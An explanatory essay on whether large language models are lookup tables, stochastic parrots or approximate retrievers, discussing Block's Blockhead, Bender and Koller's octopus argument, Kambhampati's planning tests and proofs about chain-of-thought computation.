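# Are Large Language Models Giant Lookup Tables or Stochastic Parrots?

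## What are language models, lookup tables and Blockhead?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes which words are likely to come next. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers make one by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the program predicts a huge body of existing text well. That text includes a good share of what people have put on the internet, so some people suspect that the models only repeat what somebody wrote before. The strongest version of this suspicion is that a model is a giant table of stored answers. Philosophers had worked out that idea in detail decades before anyone could build a system it might apply to.

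### How a language model works

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for instance, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) uses the example of the unfinished sentence "The cat is on the". The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, written P(next token | all the tokens so far). "Mat" might be the most likely, with "roof" and "table" well below it. The program then adds one of the likely tokens to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model and predicts again. Everything a model writes is produced by repeating these steps.

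The predictions come from a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, or parameters, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, in which each layer also mixes in information from other tokens in the text, so the numbers that represent "it" can come to reflect the noun "it" refers to.

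Training begins with random weights, so the model's first predictions are no better than chance. At each step, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that comes next in the training corpus, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this many times. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or nearly thirty tokens per weight. After training, the developers freeze the weights. Some products add web search as a separate tool, but the model itself no longer has access to the corpus, so anything it retains from the corpus must be in the weights in some form.

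This long first stage is pretraining. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), it produces a base model that continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers first train it on selected prompts paired with good responses. Then people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and developers use its scores to adjust the original model's weights. This last step is a form of reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely whether or not they match any existing text.

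Reasoning models take reinforcement learning further, using it to learn to generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer (*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from making models larger. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* why writing out steps should matter. One pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, so it allows only a fixed number of sequential operations, however hard the problem. A model that writes down a partial result can read it back and continue from there. They cite an idealized mathematical result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that a transformer that may write t intermediate tokens can simulate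 any computation of t steps on a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. The result concerns what such a network could do with suitable weights and leaves open what training produces.

### Tables, procedures and new cases

A lookup table is a stored list that pairs each possible input with an output. One example is a classroom multiplication table that runs up to 12 × 12 and so has 144 entries. Anyone who can find the right row and column can read off that 7 × 8 is 56 without knowing what multiplication is. The table has no entry for 13 × 12, so a person who has only the table can't answer that problem. Someone who knows a procedure for multiplying can split it into 10 × 12 and 3 × 12, then add 120 and 36 to get 156.

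The two methods also differ in how much they need to store. A table for every pair of numbers up to a million needs a trillion entries. Long multiplication needs the same half page of instructions as it does for small numbers, though it takes more steps to carry out. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) bases a measure on this contrast. A table with m entries of b bits each scores log₂ m divided by mb, which approaches zero as the table grows. At 8 bits an entry, the classroom table scores about 0.006. The measure is a proposal about how to use the word "intelligence", which readers are free to reject, but it does capture why a bigger table doesn't look like progress, since every new answer needs a new entry.

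A pupil who multiplies and one who recites the times table on the wall give identical answers for the 144 products in the table, so a teacher who asks only about those products cannot tell them apart. She can ask about a product that is not in the table, or she can find out how the pupil arrives at the answer. Most research on language models and retrieval takes one of these two approaches.

A language model memorizes when it stores particular training examples in its weights and so can reproduce them. It generalizes when it performs correctly on inputs that were not in its training corpus. One system can do both. Most adults remember 7 × 8 and work out 13 × 12, and the fact that someone has memorized the small products is little evidence of whether they can do the large ones.

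Generalization also comes in degrees. Suppose a learner sees 130 of the 144 products and has to fill in the remaining 14, which are surrounded by familiar ones. If 7 × 8 is missing, the learner might estimate it by averaging 7 × 7 and 7 × 9, which gives exactly 56. 4,812 × 977 is far outside the range of the examples. XIII × XII is outside it in another way, because the numbers are small but the notation has changed. Researchers call an input out of distribution when it differs from the training examples in a way that matters for the task.

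Statisticians use "interpolation" for prediction in regions that the training examples support well, and "extrapolation" for prediction where they offer little or no support. As Millière and Buckner note in their 2026 survey, the distinction presupposes a suitable notion of similarity. In multiplication, one can say how far 13 is from 12, but there is no agreed way to measure how far a new legal question or a new proof is from trillions of tokens of text. Critics and defenders of the models can therefore look at the same success and disagree about whether the case was new.

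### Block's conversation machine

The best-known imaginary lookup table stores conversations instead of products, and its inventors meant it as an objection to a test for machine thinking. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a computer and a human, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. The computer may answer in any way that might mislead the interrogator. Many readers took the test to assume that anything able to respond sensibly to whatever one says to it is thereby intelligent.

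In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block tried to refute that claim. He first fixes the length of the test, say at an hour. A typist can produce only so many sentences in an hour, and English has only so many words, so the number of possible hour-long strings of sentences is finite, though enormous. Some of those strings read as a conversation in which at least one party makes sense throughout. Block imagines a "very large and clever team" that uses a very large grant and a very long time to list them all. To make the replies convincing, the team imitates a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha answering questions at a teletype.

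The machine that uses the list is very simple. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The interrogator answers with C. The machine then finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up. Each search matches the whole conversation so far, so the replies can refer back to earlier remarks. If the interrogator mentions a toothache at the start and asks much later what was hurting, the matching strings are ones in which Aunt Bertha answers correctly. Block also describes a version that stores the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply under each possible remark, so that the machine doesn't have to store the same openings repeatedly.

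Such a machine could respond sensibly throughout any conversation that fits in the hour. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit it shows belongs to the people who wrote the strings. If he is right, the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether behavior counts as intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* reports that philosophers often treat the example, now called Blockhead, as a knockdown objection to the Turing test.

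Nobody could build Blockhead, because its table would need too many entries. Block estimates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and people exchange a hundred sentences in an hour, then an hour of conversation allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Even for a conversation of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* counts 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. Block replies that his argument needs only a logically possible machine, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

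The idea predates 1981. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out in 1956 that a machine could in principle look up every response in a "dictionary" covering all possible inputs, including the history of the exchange. They wrote that such a machine would pass Turing's test without matching the usual idea of thinking. Jack Copeland, who quotes them in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, thinks this objection doesn't refute what Turing claimed. On his reading, Turing offered a criterion that holds in the actual world, where no computer could store or search such a table, not a definition that had to hold in every conceivable world. Both sides can agree that the table is impossible in practice and that it would not think, but they disagree about how much Turing was claiming.

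### Four questions that get confused

Someone who calls a language model a lookup table may be making any of several claims, and evidence about one is often barely relevant to the others.

The literal version of the claim, which is the easiest to assess, is that a model stores an entry for each input and looks it up. A model computes probabilities for any string of tokens that fits in its input, including strings nobody has written. In 2024 Millière and Buckner estimated that large models have between 10¹⁰ and 10¹² weights, and a model a thousand times larger still could not store 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. In a later survey, they reject the literal claim outright but grant that models memorize some training passages word for word.

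A language model that isn't a lookup table might still only recombine pieces of its training text. This is closer to what most critics mean, including those who call the models stochastic parrots. How serious this criticism is depends on the size of the pieces. Stitching together whole paragraphs is close to copying, but every English sentence recombines familiar words, and long multiplication recombines steps the pupil has already practiced. If the pieces are abstract enough, recombining them may be a way of solving problems. Millière and Buckner point out that empiricist philosophers following David Hume have explained much of human thought in roughly this way.

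Whether a model reasons depends on how it reaches its answers. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search through intermediate steps, in which the next step and when to stop both depend on what the search has found so far. Other researchers use different definitions, and people who disagree about whether models reason sometimes disagree only about which definition to use.

Whether a model understands its answers is a separate question, and the hardest to pin down, because philosophers disagree about what understanding is. A pocket calculator computes 13 × 12 without having the answer stored, but few people would say that it understands numbers. So showing that a model computes its answers would not settle whether it understands them. Equally, even if no computer program understands anything, it would not follow that a model retrieves its answers from storage.

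Knowing that a model learned to predict the next token doesn't settle any of these questions. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that such a model only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason or understand. The argument leaves out post-training, and the objective that shaped a system is not a full account of what the system does. In their earlier paper, they compare it to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers hitting strings. Rejecting this argument doesn't show that any particular model reasons. Evidence for that has to come from studying the trained model.

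The answers can also differ between tasks, as Nwadike and colleagues illustrate with test questions. One asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. A person who has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" could hardly derive it, so a correct reply may well be plain recall. Another says that Sammy wanted to go where the people were and asks where he might go. The association between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick the right option, "populated areas". They call this kind of success "comprehension", in a much weaker sense than the everyday one. A third question describes a study in which an education program for young children improved their later success at school, and asks for the flaw in concluding that the program would help all children. The answer is that many of the children studied had already received other education. They argue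 that finding this answer requires working through several readings of the argument.

The wording of a question does not determine what process a given model will use to answer it. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type and another that has seen ten thousand. On the next problem of that type, the first model may have to work step by step while the second only follows a familiar pattern, and both may print the same correct number.

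## What does it mean to call a language model a stochastic parrot?

The phrase "stochastic parrot" dates from 2021, and the argument it rests on is a year older. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, claimed that a system trained only on the form of language has no way, even in principle, to learn what the language means. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller works on language technology at Saarland University. They wrote about models such as BERT and GPT-2, which other researchers and the press had begun to describe as "understanding" text. ("NLU" is short for natural language understanding.)

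### The octopus argument

Two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and type messages to each other over an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen either island, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict B's replies to A with great accuracy. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

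The octopus has no trouble with small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It has noticed that these words appear in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", and that B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller say that the octopus would fail here, because a useful answer depends on knowing which things the words stand for. GPT-2 answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it a similar plea.

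The story supports an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, and those intents are about something outside language.
2. Text alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out that relation.
3. So a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it sees.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I. E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains the pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a particular window open, and the window isn't a piece of language. An intent can also involve something abstract outside language, such as a bank account. For a computer program, they take the meaning to be the function from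 its inputs to its outputs. A model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but with no record of what any program does when it runs, has only the e's.

They also consider the objection that an octopus with enough text could keep giving sensible answers without learning any meaning. They respond that people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This response assumes that a system without meaning can succeed only by storing answers, as Blockhead does. A pocket calculator is a counterexample, because it computes its answers without understanding them.

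Critics often call the whole argument circular. In the online essay *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges says that if meaning is defined as involving something outside language, and the training data is language, the conclusion follows without anyone looking at a model. But the conclusion doesn't follow from those two points alone, because a learner can sometimes infer a relation to something its data doesn't contain, as astronomers do when they work out from starlight what stars are made of. Premise 2 gives one answer to the substantive question of whether text carries enough traces of the world for such an inference, but the octopus story doesn't establish that premise. The story depends on the reader agreeing that the octopus would be lost when the bear arrives, and a reader who thinks a vast amount of text would have taught it about sticks and bears has no reason to agree.

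### The 2021 paper

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) adopted this argument and gave it its name. The passage that supplied the title describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities of how the forms combine and "without any reference to meaning".

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is mostly about the risks of building ever larger language models. None of the concerns it raises depends on whether a model stores its answers. It discusses the energy that training uses, the harm that climate change does to communities unlikely to benefit from the models, the way text scraped from the internet overrepresents dominant viewpoints, and datasets so large that nobody documents what is in them. It recommends considering environmental impact and financial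 cost first and collecting only as much data as one can document. The parrot passage supports a warning that readers tend to find meaning in fluent text whether or not anyone put it there.

### A task, an algorithm or a lack of meaning

In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025) distinguishes two claims in the passage. It may mean only that models generate text by combining tokens according to their distribution in a corpus. He calls this claim trivial because it describes the task a model solves without specifying the algorithm that solves it. One can check the claim by looking up how the developers trained the model. It describes GPT-3 well but is incomplete for a chatbot that was also trained with reinforcement learning. Test scores are not evidence for or against it.

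The passage may instead describe the algorithm. On this reading, "haphazardly stitching together" means that the model draws at random from a stored table of token combinations from its training data. Test results can count against this claim, because a table has no entry for an input unlike anything that went into it. Yetman cites a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small model on millions of records of the board game Othello, written as lists of moves with no rules or picture of the board. The moves it predicted were legal up to 99.99 percent of the time. The researchers then retrained it on data with a quarter of the possible game tree missing and tested it on ordinary games, including the missing part. It chose legal moves 99.98 percent of the time, which a table of observed sequences could not do. The result shows that training only on sequence prediction can produce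 something other than a table. It doesn't show how a commercial chatbot answers a legal question, because the model was trained on only one game.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tests the algorithm claim on general-purpose models. It defines the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis" as the view that surface patterns, such as which tokens occur near each other, can explain a model's behavior. The researchers described fictional languages whose rules combine rare features with features that no known language has, then asked models to produce output in these languages without seeing example sentences. In this setup, familiar word patterns often suggest a wrong answer. They tested each rule 50 times on GPT-4o, Qwen with and without its reasoning mode, OLMo, and a Llama base model. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations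 matched the answer key exactly.

These are early results from part of a larger planned set, on models well behind the current best, and performance varied a lot between models. But one clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim that models cannot do something, and Zimmerman and colleagues present their results as such a counterexample. They say they are making no claim about humanlike understanding, or even about reasoning. A critic can also give up the claim of exact storage and argue for a looser process, such as the approximate retrieval that the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes, which the Othello result does not rule out.

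The third possible claim is that a model produces text "without any reference to meaning", which could be true even if the model is not a lookup table. What counts as evidence for this claim depends on a theory of meaning, and no measurement of a model will settle which theory is right. Bender and Koller require a link to communicative intents. Gyges points to theories in which an expression's meaning consists at least partly of its patterns of use or its role in inference and action, and text contains plenty of both. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) goes further and follows the linguist Witold Mańczak in defining a language as the totality of its texts. On that view, language does not need the "grounded meaning" that the critics' theory requires. Bender and Koller had anticipated this kind of reply and thought it left out what people use language for, which is to communicate something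 to somebody.

Measurements can bear on premise 2, though. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider chatbots that developers train further for factual accuracy. The internal states that survive this training are those that help the model give true answers, and they help because they carry information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such states can refer to the world even though the model has never seen it. They suggest more tentatively that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, most plausibly in a closed domain such as a board game.

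Gyges adds a 2024 result by Huh and colleagues, who found that networks trained only on text and networks trained only on images develop similar internal structures, and that the similarity grows with scale. This bears on another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, in which a system learns from English text and a separate set of photographs, then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller assumed that the data contained nothing to connect the text to the photographs. If the two kinds of training lead to similar structures, the data may contain some of that connection, although similar structures are far from enough to let the system answer the question about the dogs.

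### What Bender and Mitchell say now

Bender and Mitchell each returned to the phrase in 2026, as Salvaggio (2026) notes in a sympathetic line-by-line reading of the original passage. In May, Bender published a set of "frequently unasked questions" about it. She wrote that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not an empirical hypothesis, and pointed out that "stochastic" already allows for new text. She is right, because a program that picks at random among likely next tokens will soon write sentences that nobody has written before. The amount of novelty can be measured, but novelty by itself doesn't count against the phrase. Bender also allowed that models trained on both images and text may meet a thin definition of understanding.

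Bender's explanation means that experiments like the one with invented languages can't test the phrase. Zimmerman and colleagues more or less grant this, since they say they are testing a claim people often take the phrase to imply, not the phrase itself. The original passage is harder to read as pure description, because it also says that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. Salvaggio takes this as a remark about what the text is based on, not about what the larger system can do. He still finds the part about the reader hard to accept, because human raters work hard to shape a chatbot's replies to suit an imagined reader.

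Mitchell's March post is titled "No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot". According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a 2025 paper by Mitchell and colleagues already recognized that models have capabilities far beyond parroting, and the post "goes much further". The essay also describes Bender as having moved the other way. Her 2025 book with Alex Hanna calls the models "souped-up autocomplete" and treats it as a confusion to apply words such as "reasoning" and "belief" to software. Salvaggio still defends the 2021 passage, but he writes in *on flocks* that he is stepping back from the parrot frame for agentic systems, in which several models and tools work together. So anyone who cites the 2021 paper as authority for a view about today's systems has to say whose view it is.

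*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* mainly criticizes the term "stochastic parrot" for being ambiguous. It counts seven claims made under that label, including that models are Markov chains, that their competence is brittle and will collapse on unfamiliar inputs, that they can't update their beliefs, that they can't answer for what they assert, and that they lack some ingredient that no computation could supply. People who hold different claims can therefore seem to agree, and the essay uses Andrew Critch's term "conflationary alliance" for such a group. When evidence refutes one claim, its defenders can switch to another without saying so. The essay concludes that some of the seven have been refuted and that others can't be. It considers the concern about answering for assertions legitimate but unrelated to cognitive ability.

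Separating the claims is useful, but the essay is wrong about at least one of them. It rejects the Markov version because transformers have rich internal states. In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next step depend only on the current state. If the state is all the text in the model's input window, then a transformer that writes one token after another is a Markov chain, however rich its internal states are. The evidence does rule out that the model is an n-gram model, which predicts the next token from counts of short token sequences in its corpus. People who say "it's just a Markov chain" usually mean that it is an n-gram model, and they wrongly treat the mathematical fact as support for that claim.

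### Are current models trained on form alone?

Even if the octopus argument is sound, it covers only systems that learn from form alone, as Bender and Koller acknowledged. They wrote that if developers add "grounding data of some kind", a system can conceivably learn meaning to the extent that the data represents communicative intent. Their example was the unit tests included in Java code on GitHub, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input. A learner that could recognize and interpret those tests would have partial grounding.

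Gyges argues that this concession now covers every leading model. GPT-4 accepted images in 2023, and its successors learn from text paired with pictures, sound and video. Developers also use reinforcement learning on code that they run, proofs that a program checks, and people's judgments of the answers. Bender and colleagues define a language model as a system trained on string prediction. Under that definition, their argument no longer applies to the systems that people argue about. Extending it to those systems makes one of its premises false.

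How much grounding this supplies depends on the case. For code, it is hard to see what is missing. Bender and Koller take a program's meaning to be what it does to its inputs, and a model rewarded when its program passes the tests gets information about exactly that. They worried that the model would have to recognize the tests, but it doesn't need to, because the developers run them. A human rater's thumbs-up gives much less information about what a sentence means. It gives some information about whether the reply served the asker's purpose, which is closer to communicative intent than anything in the octopus's cable. Bender's concession about image-and-text models supports the same conclusion, though a thin definition of understanding may leave out most of what she cares about.

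### From training objective to ability

People who call a model a stochastic parrot often predict that it won't be able to plan, prove anything, or handle a new problem, because it only learned to continue text. Inferring a model's abilities from its training objective in this way is what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, and Grzankowski (2024) also rejects the inference in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*.

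The history in Bender and colleagues' 2021 paper shows that a language model's objective doesn't determine what it can do. Their definition of a language model covers both n-gram systems and transformers. They describe an n-gram model of English, built for machine translation, that held 1.8 trillion sequences. That model worked from a stored list of sequences and counts. GPT-3 had the same kind of objective, to predict text, but it met that objective in a very different way and had different abilities.

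Facts about training can sometimes set limits on what a model can do. Millière and Buckner mention mathematical proofs that a transformer of a given design cannot carry out certain computations. Such a proof works because it covers every set of weights that training could produce. The octopus argument is meant to be just as general, so it isn't merely an instance of the redescription fallacy. But its conclusion is about meaning, and it would need a further premise to establish a limit on ability, namely that some task is impossible for a system without meaning.

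Bender and Koller did make a risky prediction when they said that the octopus would fail to help A against the bear. Gyges argues that models have since falsified it, and cites a case from Bubeck and colleagues (2023), who asked an early version of GPT-4, supposedly trained on text alone, how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It proposed laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid, with the laptop on top of them, then the bottle, then the nail on the bottle cap. One anecdote from 2023 is weak evidence, and nobody outside OpenAI can check the model's training data, but the octopus was supposed to be unable to give this kind of answer.

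Another passage in their paper shows how such a prediction can lose its content. Researchers had begun to build translation systems from separate bodies of text in two languages, without paired sentences. Bender and Koller remark that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest that accurate translation perhaps doesn't require understanding. That may well be true, but one could say the same of weapon-making, proofs or any other task. The 2021 paper says that language models succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". This is a substantial claim if one lists those tasks in advance, because a success at any other task would then count against it. But if one adds a task to the list whenever a model manages it, no result can count against the claim, and nobody can use it to predict what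 the next model will fail at.

If "stochastic parrot" is a description that no experiment bears on, as Bender now says, then a model's success at mathematics doesn't count against it, but the phrase also gives no reason to expect the model to fail. Ability may not depend on meaning at all. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that models can learn to reason as a behavior, by imitating and refining what successful reasoners do, without fully understanding the concepts.

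The description can still support other conclusions. Salvaggio uses the phrase to mean, roughly, systems that produce fluent text without informed intention or accountability. Someone who reads a chatbot's medical advice has good reason to ask who is accountable for it, even when the advice is correct.

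## What is approximate retrieval, and how does it differ from a lookup table?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, thinks language models retrieve their answers, but not from exact stored entries. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) explains that a database indexes its records and returns them exactly, while a model rebuilds a likely continuation of the prompt word by word, from patterns in its training corpus. He calls this approximate retrieval, and he calls the models "n-gram models on steroids". A classroom multiplication table with no entry for 13 × 12 can't give an answer, but an approximate retriever would always return something, perhaps 144, because 12 × 12 is close by. On this account, models both write new text and invent facts because they mix patterns freely and can't guarantee to reproduce any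 stored answer whole.

Kambhampati accepts that such a system can get reasoning problems right, but he worries that the right answers may come from memory. Interviewers used to ask job candidates why manhole covers are round. Once the question was famous, a good answer mostly showed that the candidate had studied lists of interview questions. His group tested GPT-4 on Blocks World, a standard planning problem about stacking blocks, and about 30 percent of its plans were correct. Its accuracy collapsed when they disguised the names of the objects and actions, a change that doesn't affect conventional planning programs.

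He also doubted that models could check their own work. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but that shouldn't help a system that only retrieves a plausible verdict. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe a test of GPT-4 on graph coloring, which requires coloring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. GPT-4 was no better at verifying colorings than at producing them. Its results got worse when it criticized its own answers, because it passed over correct colorings it had already found.

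### Constant time for every token

*Position* also contains an argument that doesn't depend on test results: a system that takes constant time to produce the next token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. Suppose someone asks whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms in first-order logic and wants a yes or a no. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if there is one. If there isn't, the search may never end, and no general rule says when to give up. A model that answers in one token makes a single pass through its layers, however hard the theorem is. (A longer prompt does take more work, but a harder one of the same length doesn't.)

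Complexity theory supports him for answers of one token. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarizes earlier proofs that a transformer that answers without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of fixed depth can solve. If standard conjectures hold, no single transformer of this kind can determine, for networks of every size, whether one point can be reached from another by following one-way links.

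But a model can write intermediate tokens before it answers, and each one adds another pass. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of intermediate tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)).

TIME(t(n)) contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps, and CoT(t(n)) contains those that some transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate tokens. How much the tokens add depends on how fast their number grows:

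- If it grows with the logarithm of n, the transformer gains little and still can't solve the problem of the one-way links.
- If it grows in proportion to n, the transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers which of a fixed number of states it is in. That is enough to follow five cups through a long series of swaps.
- If it grows with the square of n, the transformer can solve the problem of the one-way links.
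- If it may grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

A transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of tokens, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). It could then run the same proof search as any other program, with the same risk of never finishing.

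The proofs also show that a system can both retrieve and compute. The transformer in the proofs writes out the Turing machine's steps as tokens. Before each new step, it recovers the current contents of the machine's tape by looking back at tokens it wrote earlier. Every step of this general-purpose computation therefore involves retrieval, but from the transformer's own recent output rather than its training text.

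Merrill and Sabharwal assume a slightly idealized transformer, with numerical precision that increases with the length of the text, although *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related proof by Li and colleagues for fixed precision. Merrill and Sabharwal's result rebuts the claim of impossibility, but it doesn't show that any trained model works this way. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated the reply in a footnote, saying that anyone who appeals to step-by-step prompts or training is changing the original prompt or training. That answer is fair when a person supplies the steps, but it is weaker when the model writes them, because the system whose reasoning is in question then includes both the model and the text it is writing.

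### From "approximate reasoning" to "compiling reasoning into retrieval"

Kambhampati's group tested o1, an early reasoning model, within weeks of its release by OpenAI in 2024. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) report that it solved 97.8 percent of 600 Blocks World problems, while the best earlier model solved 62.6 percent. They described earlier models as approximate retrievers and o1 as an "approximate reasoner". OpenAI had published few details, so the group could only guess at the cause of the improvement. They suggested reinforcement learning on chains of thought, perhaps combined with a search over alternative chains while the model was answering.

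They also found that o1 solved only 23.6 percent of 110 larger problems, which needed at least 20 steps. Given 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognized 27 as impossible and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 of the original problems in about a tenth of a second each, while o1 took 40 seconds per problem.

By 2025 the group was less willing to call this reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, which solved 97 percent of the same 600 problems, and had explained how it trained the model. R1 produces its answers token by token in the ordinary way, with no separate search. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, ask whether such models have moved beyond approximate retrieval and answer that "the jury is still out". They find it strange to say that R1 scales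 its computation to the problem, since even the first ChatGPT wrote longer answers to some prompts than to others. That is true, but by Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem the number of tokens limits the computation in old and new models alike.

Kambhampati and colleagues base their own account on how the model is trained. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds already, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. As the process is repeated on longer and harder problems, the model's first guesses gradually come to reflect the checker's verdicts. They call this "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval".

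That seems accurate as a description of the training, but it doesn't tell us what the training produces. A pupil who practices multiplication against an answer key also turns checked attempts into habits, and she may memorize more products or learn a method that works on any numbers. "Compiling" would be a good word for either, though in computing a compiled program usually still carries out the computation.

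The 2025 paper also warns against reading intermediate tokens as a record of thought. The group examined models that other researchers had trained on traces, the written-out working of search algorithms. A significant share of the traces these models wrote were invalid by the algorithm's own rules, yet some of the invalid ones still ended in a correct answer. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the lab also replaced a model's correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones without lowering its performance on a formal reasoning task. These results are good reasons not to trust the text as an explanation, but much weaker reasons to think the answer was retrieved, because the model could still have computed it in a way the text doesn't show. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the tokens are an important part of the process that leads to the answer but not a faithful explanation of it.

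Improvement from extra steps doesn't prove that a model is reasoning, either. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) tested whether frontier models, including Claude Opus 5, could recall known properties of molecules digit for digit. Extra reasoning steps also helped the models retrieve these stored values, though the study didn't establish why.

### Sorting by similarity

Yetman discusses two other writers' comparisons that express much the same idea. Saba compares a language model to a fuzzy hash table. A hash table sorts entries into buckets so a program can find them quickly, and a fuzzy one puts similar inputs into the same bucket and gives them similar outputs. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of all the text on the web. JPEG files save space by discarding detail, which the computer replaces with an approximation when it displays the picture. Chiang thinks this kind of compression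 makes a model's output look new without giving the model any real ability to reason.

Chiang's claim that a search for an exact quotation will never succeed is too strong, since models do reproduce some passages word for word. A larger problem is that finding the rule behind the data is itself a way to compress it. The shortest way to store a very large multiplication table is to write down how to multiply. A blurry copy would also take up less space than the full table, so calling a model a compressor doesn't settle whether it is more like the rule or the blurry copy.

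Yetman illustrates fuzzy matching with a toy program that translates English words into French by comparing their pairs of adjacent letters. It stores "cat" (ca, at) with *chat*, and "kitten" (ki, it, tt, te, en) with *chaton*. An exact table has no entry for "kitty". The fuzzy program breaks it into ki, it, tt and ty, finds three pairs in common with "kitten" and none with "cat", and answers *chaton*, a reasonable translation. But given "mitten", it finds four pairs in common with "kitten" and answers *chaton* again. A program that compared words by the other words that appear near them in sentences would be more likely to match "kitty" with "cat" and "mitten" with "glove". The abilities of a fuzzy table depend almost entirely on the features it uses to judge similarity.

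Yetman replies to the critics that the buckets are representations. The program compares a new input with stored features and computes an output from the match, so approximate retrieval is one way of using representations rather than an alternative to them. This seems right, but it doesn't settle much about ability, since the letter pairs are features too and they lead the program to confuse a mitten with a kitten.

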